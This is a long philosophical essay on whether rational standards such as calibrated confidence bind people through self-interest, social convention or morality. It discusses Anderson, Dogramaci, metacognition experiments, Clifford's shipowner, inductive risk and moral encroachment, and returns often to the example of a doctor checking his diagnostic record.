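Elizabeth Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, criticises the picture of people as calculating and self-interested. She says we judge probabilities badly, care about money we have already spent, and don't order our preferences consistently. We also cooperate when it isn't in our interest. In experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, people playing employers offered more than the effort they could enforce was likely to earn them, and people playing workers responded by working considerably harder than they had to. Employers also paid to punish shirkers they would never deal with again.

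These findings count against the view that people are self-interested. But they don't show that people who misjudge probabilities are reasoning as they should, and an economist can still say that these people are making mistakes that leave them worse off.

Anderson's argument about penalties is more relevant to why standards bind. Suppose a hospital relied on doctors to punish colleagues for overconfidence. Punishing a colleague takes trouble, so a self-interested doctor would leave it to others. The hospital could ask doctors to punish anyone who failed to punish, but that would take trouble too, and people rarely do it. Anderson concludes that some people must accept a norm before anyone will enforce it, and whatever leads them to enforce it also gives them a reason to follow it. If she is right, penalties can support a standard but can't be the basic reason people comply with it.

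Her argument is about social norms, which she distinguishes from norms of rationality, and it works less well for losses that nobody has to enforce. A bookmaker takes an overconfident customer's money because he wants it, not because he disapproves of her. An overconfident driver can crash on an icy road without anyone having a motive to harm him. In such cases no regress arises, so the argument from average loss still holds. But that argument applies only to people who bear the results of their own mistakes, and most of the harm from Ben's wrong diagnoses falls on his patients. If he cares about them, he has a reason to prevent that harm, but the reason is not self-interest.

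Economists could avoid these problems by saying that they only assume rationality and don't recommend it. Some think people really do choose the best means to their ends, given their beliefs. Others treat this assumption as a useful fiction that produces good predictions. In *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, Tiefensee (2015) argues that both groups are wrong, because the assumption is normative. When we call a choice irrational, we are criticising it. And if John wants to get to Berlin and agrees that the train is the most rational way to get there, we expect him to take it.

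Tiefensee adds, following Davidson, that we can't understand people as agents without this norm. When a man drinks a glass of water, we suppose that he was thirsty and believed it was water, because those attitudes would make drinking it sensible. People can be irrational in particular ways, but if no beliefs and desires could make sense of anything a person did, we could no longer regard her as acting. Tiefensee doesn't extend this to self-interest, since a person who neglects her own material advantage is still an agent.

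If she is right, the threat of loss can't be the foundation of rational standards. It moves people to act only if they already take suitable means to avoid what they don't want, which is the standard it was supposed to explain. Her argument that "irrational" is a term of criticism is less persuasive as an account of why the standard binds, because "unfashionable" is a term of criticism too. The argument about agency is more fundamental, but it requires very little of an agent. When Ben ordered tests by feel, before he saw the hospital's record, he was already choosing what he thought were the best means, so this standard gave him no reason to find out whether his doubts were reliable.

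## Do rational standards come from life with other people?

Ben's hospital showed him a record of his readings, and from it he discovered that his doubts were useless. People often learn about their mistakes from others, and several philosophers and psychologists think that rational standards themselves have a social source. They make three different proposals. People may call one another irrational in order to get everyone to reason alike. They may hold themselves to explicit standards because they have to justify themselves to others. Or they may learn from others how to tell when they are likely to be right. Any of these could be true without the others, and whether any of them explains why people ought to comply with rational standards is a separate question.

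### What people achieve by calling each other irrational

Dogramaci (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, asks what we would lose if words like "irrational" disappeared. Two well-known examples raise a puzzle for the obvious answer, that these words steer people towards true beliefs. In one, Norman has reliable clairvoyant visions, but he doesn't know he has this power and has no evidence for what he comes to believe. Many people would call his beliefs irrational. In the other, a demon feeds Dupe false experiences. Dupe is wrong about almost everything around him, but people tend to call his beliefs rational because he responds sensibly to what he seems to see. If these words steer people towards true beliefs, we would expect people to criticise Dupe's beliefs rather than Norman's.

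Dogramaci's solution starts from the observation that we criticise the way someone forms beliefs, which he calls a rule, more than any single belief. Suppose a gambler thinks after every run of bad luck that his luck is due to turn. If he drops the belief tonight and forms it again tomorrow, he deserves the same criticism. The argument then goes as follows:

1. People generally follow the rules they praise and avoid the ones they criticise.
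2. People enjoy praise and hate criticism, so by judging each other they push each other towards the same rules.
3. If everyone follows the same rules, each person can trust what honest people tell her, because they have drawn the conclusion she would have drawn from their evidence.
4. Each person can therefore use far more evidence than she could gather alone.

The third step assumes that she can trust her own rules. Dogramaci takes this for granted, since the alternative is to doubt everything.

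He calls the view "epistemic communism". It explains the treatment of Norman, because nobody could rely on his visions without first checking many of them independently, and it takes much less effort for everyone to use the same rules. Norman can still use his gift, since other people can tell him that his visions are reliable, which gives him a reason to believe them that everybody accepts. Dupe already follows the shared rules and only needs better evidence.

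Dogramaci thinks criticism can change habits that argument can't. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory on very little data would judge a new argument just as hastily, and someone who doubts global warming despite overwhelming data would judge it just as cautiously. But the sting of disapproval might still change their habits. Criticism also helps because people are better at spotting other people's biases than their own.

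Dogramaci uses election polls to illustrate how relying on other people's conclusions can lead to mistakes. Early polls favoured Hillary Clinton for her party's nomination, and later ones favoured Barack Obama. Someone who remembered only the conclusions that a woman would win and that a black candidate would win might wrongly infer that a black woman would win.

A more serious limitation is that people can follow the same rules with different skill. Two clinicians may have learned the same method for reading scans, but if one has poorer eyesight, his colleague can't treat his conclusions as her own. She also needs to know how often he is right.

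### Leaving the criticism to others

Tebben and Waterman (2014), in *Epistemic Free Riders and Reasons to Trust Testimony*, object that people have little incentive to criticise each other. Correcting someone takes time, and everyone benefits from trustworthy testimony whether or not they helped make it trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes how people reason in such situations. Each person thinks that if others do the work, she will benefit without contributing, and if they don't, her contribution won't be enough, so she is better off doing nothing either way. If everyone reasons this way, nobody criticises anyone and the shared rules break down.

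Tebben and Waterman's own solution is to treat testimony as something people can withhold and trade. A person who criticises others well shows that she uses the right rules, so other people value her testimony more and come to her for feedback.

Graham, Bachman and colleagues (2015), in *Epistemic Evaluations*, doubt both the problem and the market solution. Criticism sometimes takes almost no effort. A man who says that Zargon created the universe out of a pizza in less than a day probably knows what his listeners think before they speak. Assessing his beliefs about the pizza's carbohydrate chemistry, however, might require going back to college. How much of this more demanding criticism a community needs is an empirical question. Courts do pay expert witnesses, but for methods that go beyond the shared ones. It is also hard to sell information that the buyer can post on the internet, and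 a reputation as a good critic may mainly attract other people's poorly thought-out ideas. Graham and colleagues suggest that people may criticise to gain influence or status, or because they have internalised a norm of doing so.

Their reply works well for absurd beliefs but less well for poor self-monitoring. Nobody could tell from a conversation that Ben's doubts were unrelated to his mistakes. Somebody had to compare 100 readings with the correct diagnoses. That kind of criticism takes a lot of work, and a colleague with her own patients would have good reason to leave it to someone else. If people do this work because they have internalised a norm, then, as Anderson argued about penalties, they already accept a standard that their criticism was supposed to explain.

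Tebben and Waterman also argue that Dogramaci's view leaves people "alienated" from what they believe. Graham and colleagues explain the objection with an example in which Abigail's disapproval causes Barney to adopt her basic rules. Because he had no reason to change, Tebben and Waterman conclude that he has no reason to trust the conclusions he reaches with the new rules, or those Abigail reaches with them and tells him. Graham and colleagues answer that how someone acquired a rule doesn't settle whether it now gives him reasons. On Dogramaci's view, people may rationally trust whatever basic rules they actually have, so Barney may now trust his new ones.

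This is a fair defence of Dogramaci's view, but it raises another problem. If Abigail had shamed Barney into replacing good rules with bad ones, he would be just as entitled to trust the bad ones.

### Giving reasons that others can check

Other philosophers connect standards with justification. Brandom treats a claim as a commitment to defend it if asked for reasons. Proust traces norms to justification, in which other people can assess a person's mistakes.

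Proust thinks that only humans have a second control loop, through which they put their actions into words and explain them to other people. This loop doesn't directly cause the action, but it gives people a stable way to store their plans and analyse how they turned out. She suggests that people learned to rehearse their intentions silently by internalising commands that others had spoken aloud. They may have begun to state their reasons to prove their good faith, or to earn a reputation as reliable allies and informants.

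According to the argumentative theory of the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber, people reason mainly to find arguments that will persuade others and to assess the arguments others give them. Nagel (2013), in *The social value of reasoning*, uses this theory to explain why people keep track of how they know things. Someone who thinks the coffee beans are in the freezer normally has some idea whether she saw them there, heard about them or worked it out. In about a quarter of the world's languages, speakers have to mark such differences grammatically in every statement. A Tibetan speaker would use a different verb ending in each of the three cases.

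Nagel doubts that people keep track of sources only because learning which ones to trust makes them more accurate. A young child who knows there is candy in a box will go to it even if he can't remember whether he saw the candy or somebody told him about it.

The distinctions that languages mark also fit a social explanation, because they reflect where the evidence is and who has access to it. Only the speaker can feel her own nausea, but anyone nearby can see the spots on her arm. If she is repeating what her doctor said, the evidence is with someone who isn't there. No known language has a compulsory marker for divine revelation or parental advice.

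This is suggestive, but grammar exists for talking to people, so it would naturally mark what listeners want to know. Children learn to track the sources of their knowledge equally fast whether or not their language requires speakers to mention those sources. That suggests the ability doesn't come from grammar, but not whether it developed for argument or for accuracy.

The reasons people give can also be wrong. Proust notes that some actions start too quickly for any deliberation, and that people may afterwards invent a deliberate reason for them. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, agrees that people's reports of their own intentions can be very inaccurate, though he thinks discussing their actions and perceptions with others helps make up for this. Proust therefore distinguishes being rational from representing oneself as rational. She criticises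 views that treat rationality purely as justification, such as Brandom's, because they leave out how well people control what they do.

Whenever Ben ordered a test, he could have told a colleague that the scan looked ambiguous, and she would have accepted this as a good reason. But his feeling that a scan was ambiguous didn't indicate whether he was likely to be mistaken.

### Learning what confidence means

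In *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), Heyes, Bang and colleagues argue that people learn much of their conscious, reportable self-monitoring from each other, though they accept that infants may inherit a simpler kind. Shea and colleagues assign the conscious kind to system 2.

A person first has to tell doubt apart from other feelings, which is difficult. In one experiment, flashing a disgusted face at people slightly changed how confident they were about an unrelated visual task. Beta blockers, which dampen bodily arousal, made people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Heyes and colleagues think that other people help by naming feelings and by arranging situations in which the feelings occur separately. A coach might tell a nervous athlete that she is "keyed up" rather than unprepared. In peek-a-boo, a baby goes from being certain where the adult is to being uncertain,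 but is surprised both when the face appears and when it disappears.

People also have to learn what a feeling indicates. When something is easy to process, they usually take that as a sign that it is familiar or true. In one experiment, people who had studied a list of faces were less accurate but more confident when the test photographs were brightly lit. But when experimenters made true statements hard to read and false ones easy, people began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Teachers give a similar lesson when they warn children to reread a multiple-choice question that seems easy, in case it is a trap.

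Finally, people have to agree on how to express confidence. If one person says "sure" when she has an 85 per cent chance of being right and another says it at 75 per cent, they will misunderstand each other. People from the same culture generally agree that "certain" is stronger than "sure", but not on the exact probability each word expresses. In laboratory studies, groups that coordinated their use of these expressions better also made more accurate decisions.

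The training experiments are the best evidence for this account. Feedback on people's confidence in a visual task also improved their calibration in a memory task, so they hadn't just learned what to say about the pictures. In another study, people randomly assigned to mindfulness training became better at judging their own memories than people who received advice about nutrition. These results show that people can learn from others how to monitor themselves, but not that most people acquire the ability this way. Heyes and colleagues also count what people learn when an experimenter makes true statements hard to read as learning from the experimenter, but someone alone could learn the same thing if true statements happened to be hard to read.

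There is less cross-cultural evidence. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Some of the difference may come from how people talk, but brain imaging suggests that not all of it does. *Overconfidence is universal?* reports that overconfidence in four populations also varied with the subject matter, people's knowledge of the task and the incentives, so a culture doesn't have one fixed level of it. Heyes and colleagues knew of no study that compared metacognitive sensitivity across cultures, and no twin study that measured its heritability. Their own account predicts that people who judge their own answers well should also be better at teaching others to do so, and they propose testing this.

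If they are right, self-monitoring may also help communities improve their knowledge over generations. Dunstone and Caldwell (2018) review this idea in *Cumulative culture and explicit metacognition*. Many animals copy others more when they are unsure, but in Heyes's view they do this without knowing any rule. A person can consciously follow the rule "Ask someone when you are unsure", so she can also think about who is likely to know. Dunstone and Caldwell find the proposal compelling but think that researchers still need to test it directly.

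### When two heads are worse than one

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested whether two people do better if they tell each other how sure they are. Each pair saw two very brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly stronger contrast than the rest, and each person said which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer.

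Let s₁ and s₂ be the two people's sensitivities, measured by how small a difference in contrast each can reliably detect (a higher number is better). Suppose each can convey only how strong her impression is compared with her own usual level of noise. The best the pair can then do is

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

The pair in effect add their two impressions together. Each person has scaled her impression by her own noise, so both contribute the same amount of noise, and the total has √2 times as much as either impression alone. But the less sensitive person contributes less information about the patches. If her sensitivity is less than about 0.41 times her partner's, the noise she adds outweighs that information, and the pair does worse than her partner would alone.

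Bahrami and colleagues compared this formula with three others. The table shows what each predicts for two pairs. In both pairs, the better member has a sensitivity of 1.

| How the pair settles disagreements | Sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 | Sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Follow the better member | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share confidence | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Share impressions and how noisy each one is | 1.28 | 1.04 |

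In the first experiment, the 15 pairs, whose members had similar ability, did better on average than their better member alone. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to some people's displays. When this left one person with less than about 0.4 times the sensitivity of the other, the pair usually did worse than the better member. This fits the prediction for sharing confidence and rules out the prediction in the last row of the table, that a pair should always gain.

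The other two experiments tested what a pair needs to outperform its better member. Pairs who learned the right answer after each trial, but could tell each other only which display they had chosen, did no better than their better member. Pairs who could talk still outperformed their better member, even though they never learned the right answers. So confidence can carry useful information between people even without feedback.

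These were small experiments with a simple visual task, and participants in the second didn't know about the added noise. If the better member of a pair had known that her partner could hardly see the patches, she could have given his confidence less weight and avoided the loss. Bahrami and colleagues advise two people of very different ability to rely on the better one's judgment instead of collaborating.

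The experiment also shows that Dogramaci's account of trust is incomplete, because both members of an unequal pair can follow the same rules and report their confidence honestly yet still do worse together than one of them would alone.

### Confident people who turn out to be wrong

Listeners pay attention to how well a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy. In a 2007 study that Heyes and colleagues cite, Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues asked people to judge witnesses as jurors would. A mistake damaged a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about it, and once the mistake was exposed, a less confident witness who had made the same one could seem more believable. Speakers therefore have a reason not to sound more confident than their accuracy warrants.

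But that reason depends on listeners finding out about the mistake. If one of Ben's patients learns years later, at another hospital, that he missed her disease, his colleagues may go on trusting him.

When listeners can't check a speaker's record, they often rely on her reputation. Jarczewski (2025), in *Wiser Together*, compares reputations to the signs in a metro system, because people need help finding the right expert just as passengers need help finding the right platform. For example, someone with a question about medieval Catalan reliquaries can go to Thomas because her friends agree that he has a doctorate in art history and has answered such questions well before. On this view, a reputation is a kind of higher-order evidence, since it bears on how far to trust what a person says. But Jarczewski warns that reputations can exaggerate the authority of privileged people and hide the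 expertise of people from oppressed groups.

Overconfidence can also spread. *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and colleagues) reports six studies of how people adjust their view of themselves to the confidence of those around them. When the researchers randomly assigned people to work in pairs, the partners converged on similar levels of overconfidence about how well they had performed compared with others. In a group where this has happened, members don't attract criticism for being too sure of themselves, because none of them stands out.

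### Could a whole community have bad standards?

Suppose doctors at two hospitals say "certain" about diagnoses that are right 80 per cent of the time. At the first hospital, everyone knows this. This use of the word is unusual but harmless, because a doctor who hears it still orders another test when an 80 per cent chance isn't good enough.

At the second hospital, all the doctors think that "certain" diagnoses are right 99 per cent of the time. If a test costs 1 and a wrong diagnosis costs 10, as in Ben's case, they expect to lose only 0.1 per patient by skipping the test. They actually lose 2, so they would do better to test everybody. These doctors use the same rules, trust each other and give reasons that their colleagues accept. They may even criticise a newcomer for wasting money on tests. Their standard is still bad, because too many of their patients get the wrong diagnosis.

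Dogramaci (2013), in *Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning*, accepts a similar point about logic, that a team of mathematicians who coordinate on an invalid rule will do badly. He thinks that convention matters only in choosing among valid rules. He imagines a man, Peirce, who immediately accepts a law of logic that other people can accept only after a proof of several steps. Peirce's rule is valid and will never lead him into error. According to Dogramaci, we call it irrational because we don't share it, and another community could have adopted it instead. He concludes that nothing deeper explains why our valid rules are the rational ones.

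In *Dogramaci's Deflationism About Rationality*, DeWitt denies that this conclusion follows from the function of the word "irrational". The argument assumes that many sets of valid rules would serve a community equally well. Dogramaci admits this may be false given how human minds work, but says it is true if we consider only the rules themselves. DeWitt finds this answer unsatisfactory. Ignoring human psychology does seem strange here, because rules can't coordinate people who can't follow them.

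An arbitrary convention can still give people reasons. It doesn't matter whether a country drives on the left or the right, but once everyone else drives on the left, a driver has an excellent reason to do the same, because she doesn't want to crash. Similarly, a doctor has a reason to use "certain" as her colleagues do if she wants them to understand her. In both cases, the convention determines what the person should do, but it gives her a reason only because something else matters.

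Some reasons for self-doubt don't depend on other people in this way. Amelia, the pilot who may be short of oxygen, would have as much reason to distrust her fuel calculation if her radio were broken and she never had to explain herself to anyone. An instructor may have taught her about hypoxia, but she would have the same reason for doubt if she had discovered its effects alone. Graham and colleagues defended Barney's new rules by arguing that a rule can give someone reasons even if he acquired it for no reason. By the same logic, a standard doesn't gain authority just because people learned it from each other.

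Living with others gives people another reason to monitor themselves. When Ben tells a colleague that he is sure, she may skip a check she would otherwise have made. If he cares whether he misleads her, he has a reason to find out how often he is right when he says he is sure.

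## Can morality decide how sure one must be?

Most people would say that Ben ought to find out how often he is right even if he doesn't care about misleading his colleagues, because his mistakes can harm patients. Moral duties seem to apply to people regardless of what they want, so morality might give rational standards an authority that self-interest and convention can't.

### The shipowner's fault

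The classic example comes from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician William Clifford. A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows it is old and has often needed repairs, and he has begun to worry that it isn't seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages, puts his trust in Providence and stops suspecting his builders. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

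Clifford holds the shipowner responsible for the deaths. The owner's sincerity does not excuse him, because he reached his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since his evidence gave him no right to his belief.

An obvious objection is that the owner's action was wrong, not his belief. He could have been certain that the ship was sound and still had her examined, because so many lives depended on her. Clifford agrees that the owner had this duty, however strong his conviction. But he thinks the belief was wrong too, because someone who already holds a belief can't investigate it as fairly as someone in doubt. He also thinks that every belief influences action sooner or later, and that each careless belief makes a person more credulous. He concludes that it is always wrong to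 believe anything on insufficient evidence, even for someone who is too busy to study the evidence.

Two variations on the story help to separate the belief from the failure to check. In the first, the owner thinks the ship may well sink and sends it anyway. He has no unjustified belief, but he is at least as guilty as Clifford's owner. In the second, the owner talks himself into confidence as Clifford's does, but he has a fixed rule that surveyors inspect every ship before it sails. They find rot, and he keeps the ship in port. His belief was just as careless, but he put nobody in danger.

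In the original story, the owner therefore seems to deserve blame mostly for risking the passengers' lives without checking the ship. His belief matters mainly because it led him to skip the check. Clifford's claim that careless beliefs make people credulous is a prediction about human character, and he gives no evidence that being careless about who played drums on a record, for example, makes anyone careless about whether a ship is safe.

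### How strong is strong enough?

Clifford's owner plainly had too little evidence, but it is harder to say how much would have been enough. No survey could have made it certain that the ship would arrive. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists face this problem whenever they accept a hypothesis, and that they can't solve it without making a moral judgement. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk:

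1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make moral judgements.

Rudner argued that we should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves this. The philosopher Heather Douglas later extended the argument to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion, such as how to classify a borderline tissue sample.

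A criminal trial shows how a moral view can produce a number. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and that correct verdicts do no harm. By the rule that told the exam candidate when to answer, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt, p, satisfies

p > 10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 0.91

If convicting an innocent person does 10 units of harm and acquitting a guilty one does 1, then convicting 100 defendants who each have an 85 per cent chance of being guilty will do about 15 × 10 = 150 units of harm, while acquitting them all will do about 85. If each has a 95 per cent chance, convicting them all will do about 50 units and acquitting them all about 95.

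If a wrongful conviction were 100 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold would rise to 0.99. If the two were equally bad, it would fall to 0.5. Two jurors who agree about all the evidence could therefore reach different verdicts because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

The threshold protects innocent people only if the jurors' confidence is accurate. Suppose jurors feel 95 per cent sure in 100 cases, but only 85 of the defendants are guilty. They will convict all 100, expecting to do 50 units of harm but actually doing 150. Anyone who thinks wrongful convictions are terrible therefore has a moral reason to care whether jurors are well calibrated.

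### Leaving the decision to others

Rudner argues that scientists cannot avoid moral judgements by reporting only how probable a hypothesis is. A chemist could say that the drug is safe with a probability of 0.98 and let a regulator decide whether that is good enough. But according to Rudner, she has then accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.98, and still has to decide whether her evidence for it is strong enough.

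Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that nobody could accept hypotheses without making value judgements, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, only assign them probabilities. Suppose tests make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, so there is no single probability at which a scientist should accept it. A scientific law is relevant to so many decisions that it makes no sense to ask how bad wrongly accepting it would be.

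Jeffrey is right that one threshold can't suit every use. He can also answer Rudner's reply, because someone can be 70 per cent confident of rain without accepting any hypothesis about her own confidence. But a chemist who publishes a figure, rather than just having one in mind, has to decide when she has checked it enough for other people to rely on it. If her equipment was faulty, a regulator may still approve dangerous drugs, however carefully he chooses the threshold. Scientists can leave the choice of threshold to others, but they remain responsible for whether their probabilities are reliable.

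### Same evidence, different stakes

In Jeffrey's example, the right action depends on whether the vaccine is for monkeys or children, but the probability that it is safe is the same in both cases. Defenders of "moral encroachment" claim that moral stakes can also change what it is rational to believe, or what a person knows, even when the evidence stays the same.

In *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind*, Fritz describes two cases. Ava parked her car four hours ago and seems to remember, though not vividly, that she parked it legally. If she is wrong, she may get a written warning. César has the same sort of memory about his own car, but a friend has told him that a deranged traffic officer will kill five people if he finds it parked illegally. Both believe their cars are legally parked, and neither gets up to check. According to defenders of moral encroachment, Ava may know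 her car is legally parked while César does not.

Their main argument is that believing something means treating the question as settled. If César were entitled to treat it as settled that his car is legally parked, it would be permissible for him to stay in his chair. It obviously isn't, so he isn't entitled to the belief. Fritz calls this version "moderate" because it depends on the moral importance of what the person might do. He defends it, as do Renée Bolinger and Sarah Moss.

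Rima Basu, Mark Schroeder and Michael Pace defend a "radical" version, on which a belief can be morally bad in itself, and its badness makes it harder to justify. In Basu and Schroeder's example, a recovering alcoholic, eight months sober, comes home from a reception smelling of wine because someone spilled a glass on his sleeve. His wife concludes that he has been drinking. He may feel that she owes him an apology for thinking so, even if she never acts on the belief.

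In the most discussed case, a real one, the African American historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a party at the exclusive Cosmos Club in Washington when a woman assumed from his race that he worked there and told him to fetch her coat. The philosopher Tamar Gendler pointed out that if nearly all the black men at the club were staff, the woman's evidence may have supported her belief. Gendler concluded that moral requirements can conflict with following the evidence. To avoid this conclusion, radical encroachers say the woman's belief was not justified.

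### Is it the belief or the behaviour?

The simplest reply is that stakes affect only what people should do. César should go and look at his car, whatever he believes about it. Stewart Cohen, for example, argues that a person can know something without being in a position to use it as a reason for a risky action. If Cohen is right, César may know that his car is legally parked and still have to check.

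Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, give a similar explanation of what happened to Franklin. They imagine a club where almost everyone from a certain ethnic group is on the staff. Sally, a union organiser from the same group, sees Jim, assumes that he works there and introduces herself, hoping to promote the union. But Jim is a member and an eminent scholar. Sally has made the same mistake as the woman at the Cosmos Club, on the same kind of evidence, but it is far from clear that she has wronged him. This suggests that the woman wronged Franklin mainly through her rude demand, or the attitudes behind it.

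Philosophers still disagree about whether stakes affect more than action. *Total pragmatic encroachment and belief–desire psychology* (2025) defends the broad view that practical considerations affect every important way of evaluating a belief as justified or known. In an abstract for the July 2026 conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, a speaker argues that the most influential views of this kind are mistaken because they can't explain how our knowledge limits what we can rationally choose.

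### Reasons of the wrong kind

Another objection starts from bribes. Suppose a demon will give $1 million to a good charity if you believe that the number of stars is even. It would be good if you believed it, but the offer doesn't make the belief any more rational. Philosophers call it a reason of the "wrong kind". (Some think that it is still a genuine reason to believe, but as Leary (2021), in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, explains, that is a separate debate. Encroachment is about reasons of the right kind.)

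Fritz thinks César's stakes pass this test. They naturally make César ask "What if I'm misremembering?", which is a question about whether his evidence is good enough to settle the matter. The moral badness of a belief doesn't pass it. You may have a strong moral reason not to be amused by a cruel joke, but the joke may still be funny. Similarly, the fact that a belief would insult someone doesn't show that the evidence for it is weak.

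Schroeder tries to avoid this problem by arguing that only false beliefs wrong people. The insult would then be part of what is bad about being mistaken, like the deaths in César's case. Fritz replies that a man who ignored what might have been a deathbed promise to his grandmother would be relieved to learn that he never made the promise. But someone who formed a racist belief about a family of diners and later became a better person wouldn't be relieved to learn that the belief had been true. The belief seems to wrong the family just as much if it is true.

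Radical encroachers also have trouble with degrees of confidence. Fritz imagines a waiter whose evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that any black diner at his restaurant will tip less than 20 per cent. If he becomes 80 per cent confident that a particular black family will tip that little, they could reasonably resent it, but his confidence matches his evidence. So morality and evidence can conflict even if nobody forms an outright belief.

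A radical encroacher might answer that morality changes the right degree of confidence too. Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that this would break the laws of probability. In one of their cases, Victor is visiting a company where few of the women are managers. He hears two women talking outside an office and assumes that neither is a manager. Suppose he knows that exactly one of the company's 100 women is a manager, but not which one. His credence that any given woman is the manager should be 1 per cent. If respect required him to raise it to 30 per cent for each woman, he would expect 30 managers among them while knowing that there is only one.

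This is a strong objection to the radical version. Moderate encroachers can accept it by saying that stakes affect only whether César should treat the question as settled, not the probability. But Babic and Johnson King (2023) point out in *Moral Encroachment Under Moral Uncertainty* that moral considerations can also conflict. For instance, believing an accusation may wrong the accused, while doubting it may wrong the accuser. It is then unclear whether morality requires more evidence or less.

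### Choosing between permitted beliefs

Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, look for a way to let morality influence belief without changing what the evidence justifies. They imagine two football fans, Liam and Noel, who use the same statistical model and are both 90 per cent confident that Manchester City will beat Norwich. Liam, who cares more about gaining a true belief, believes that City will win, while Noel, who cares more about avoiding a false one, suspends judgement. Neither has misread the evidence, and Quanbeck and Worsnip think that both attitudes are reasonable.

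If evidence often permits both belief and suspended judgement, morality can help to decide between them. The wife who smells wine has strong evidence that her husband has been drinking, but it doesn't require her to conclude that he has. She can suspend judgement while staying highly confident, and morally she should. A bribe to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 is different, because the evidence doesn't permit that belief.

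This compromise is attractive because it explains why the husband might deserve an apology without denying that his wife responded reasonably to her evidence. It works less well when the evidence is overwhelming. Goodsell and Hawthorne describe a club that had never had a non-white member until this morning, when its racist owner had an unforeseeable change of heart and admitted Jacob. Jerry, who saw the old policy in force yesterday, assumes that Jacob is on the staff. Jerry's evidence hardly seems to leave the question open, so if his belief wrongs Jacob, morality and evidence conflict. Quanbeck and Worsnip accept that such conflicts are possible but doubt that critics have found a case in which a conflict would be implausible.

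### A duty to check

Morality could require Ben to find out how reliable his readings are without changing what it is rational for him to believe about a scan. The arguments support this duty to check much better than they support a moral standard for rational belief.

When Ben ordered tests by feel, he missed errors he would have caught by testing everybody. His patients stood to benefit from his learning this, whether or not he cared about them or had ever suspected a problem. Clifford's point that the shipowner must have his ship examined even if he is certain it is safe applies equally to Ben. The arguments about higher-order evidence gave people only weak reasons to look for evidence about their own reliability, but other people's safety can be a strong reason.

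The duty has limits, which depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it is to check. The duty may also fall on someone else. Ben's hospital has the biopsy results and can compare them with his readings far more easily than he can. If he had no way of learning the results, it would be unfair to blame him for not knowing his record.

Someone can also neglect this duty without being irrational. A fully insured shipowner who cares nothing for his passengers might have his ship surveyed, correctly estimate that it has a 20 per cent chance of sinking, and send it to sea because he will make money whether or not it sinks. His beliefs fit the evidence and one another, and his plan serves his goals, but he is morally at fault because he is willing to let people drown.

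Morality can still affect what rationality requires of a person through his own moral beliefs. If Ben came to believe that he owed it to his patients to check his record but didn't intend to do it, his attitudes would conflict, and he would be irrational as well as negligent. He could remove the conflict by giving up the moral belief, but that wouldn't make his patients any safer.
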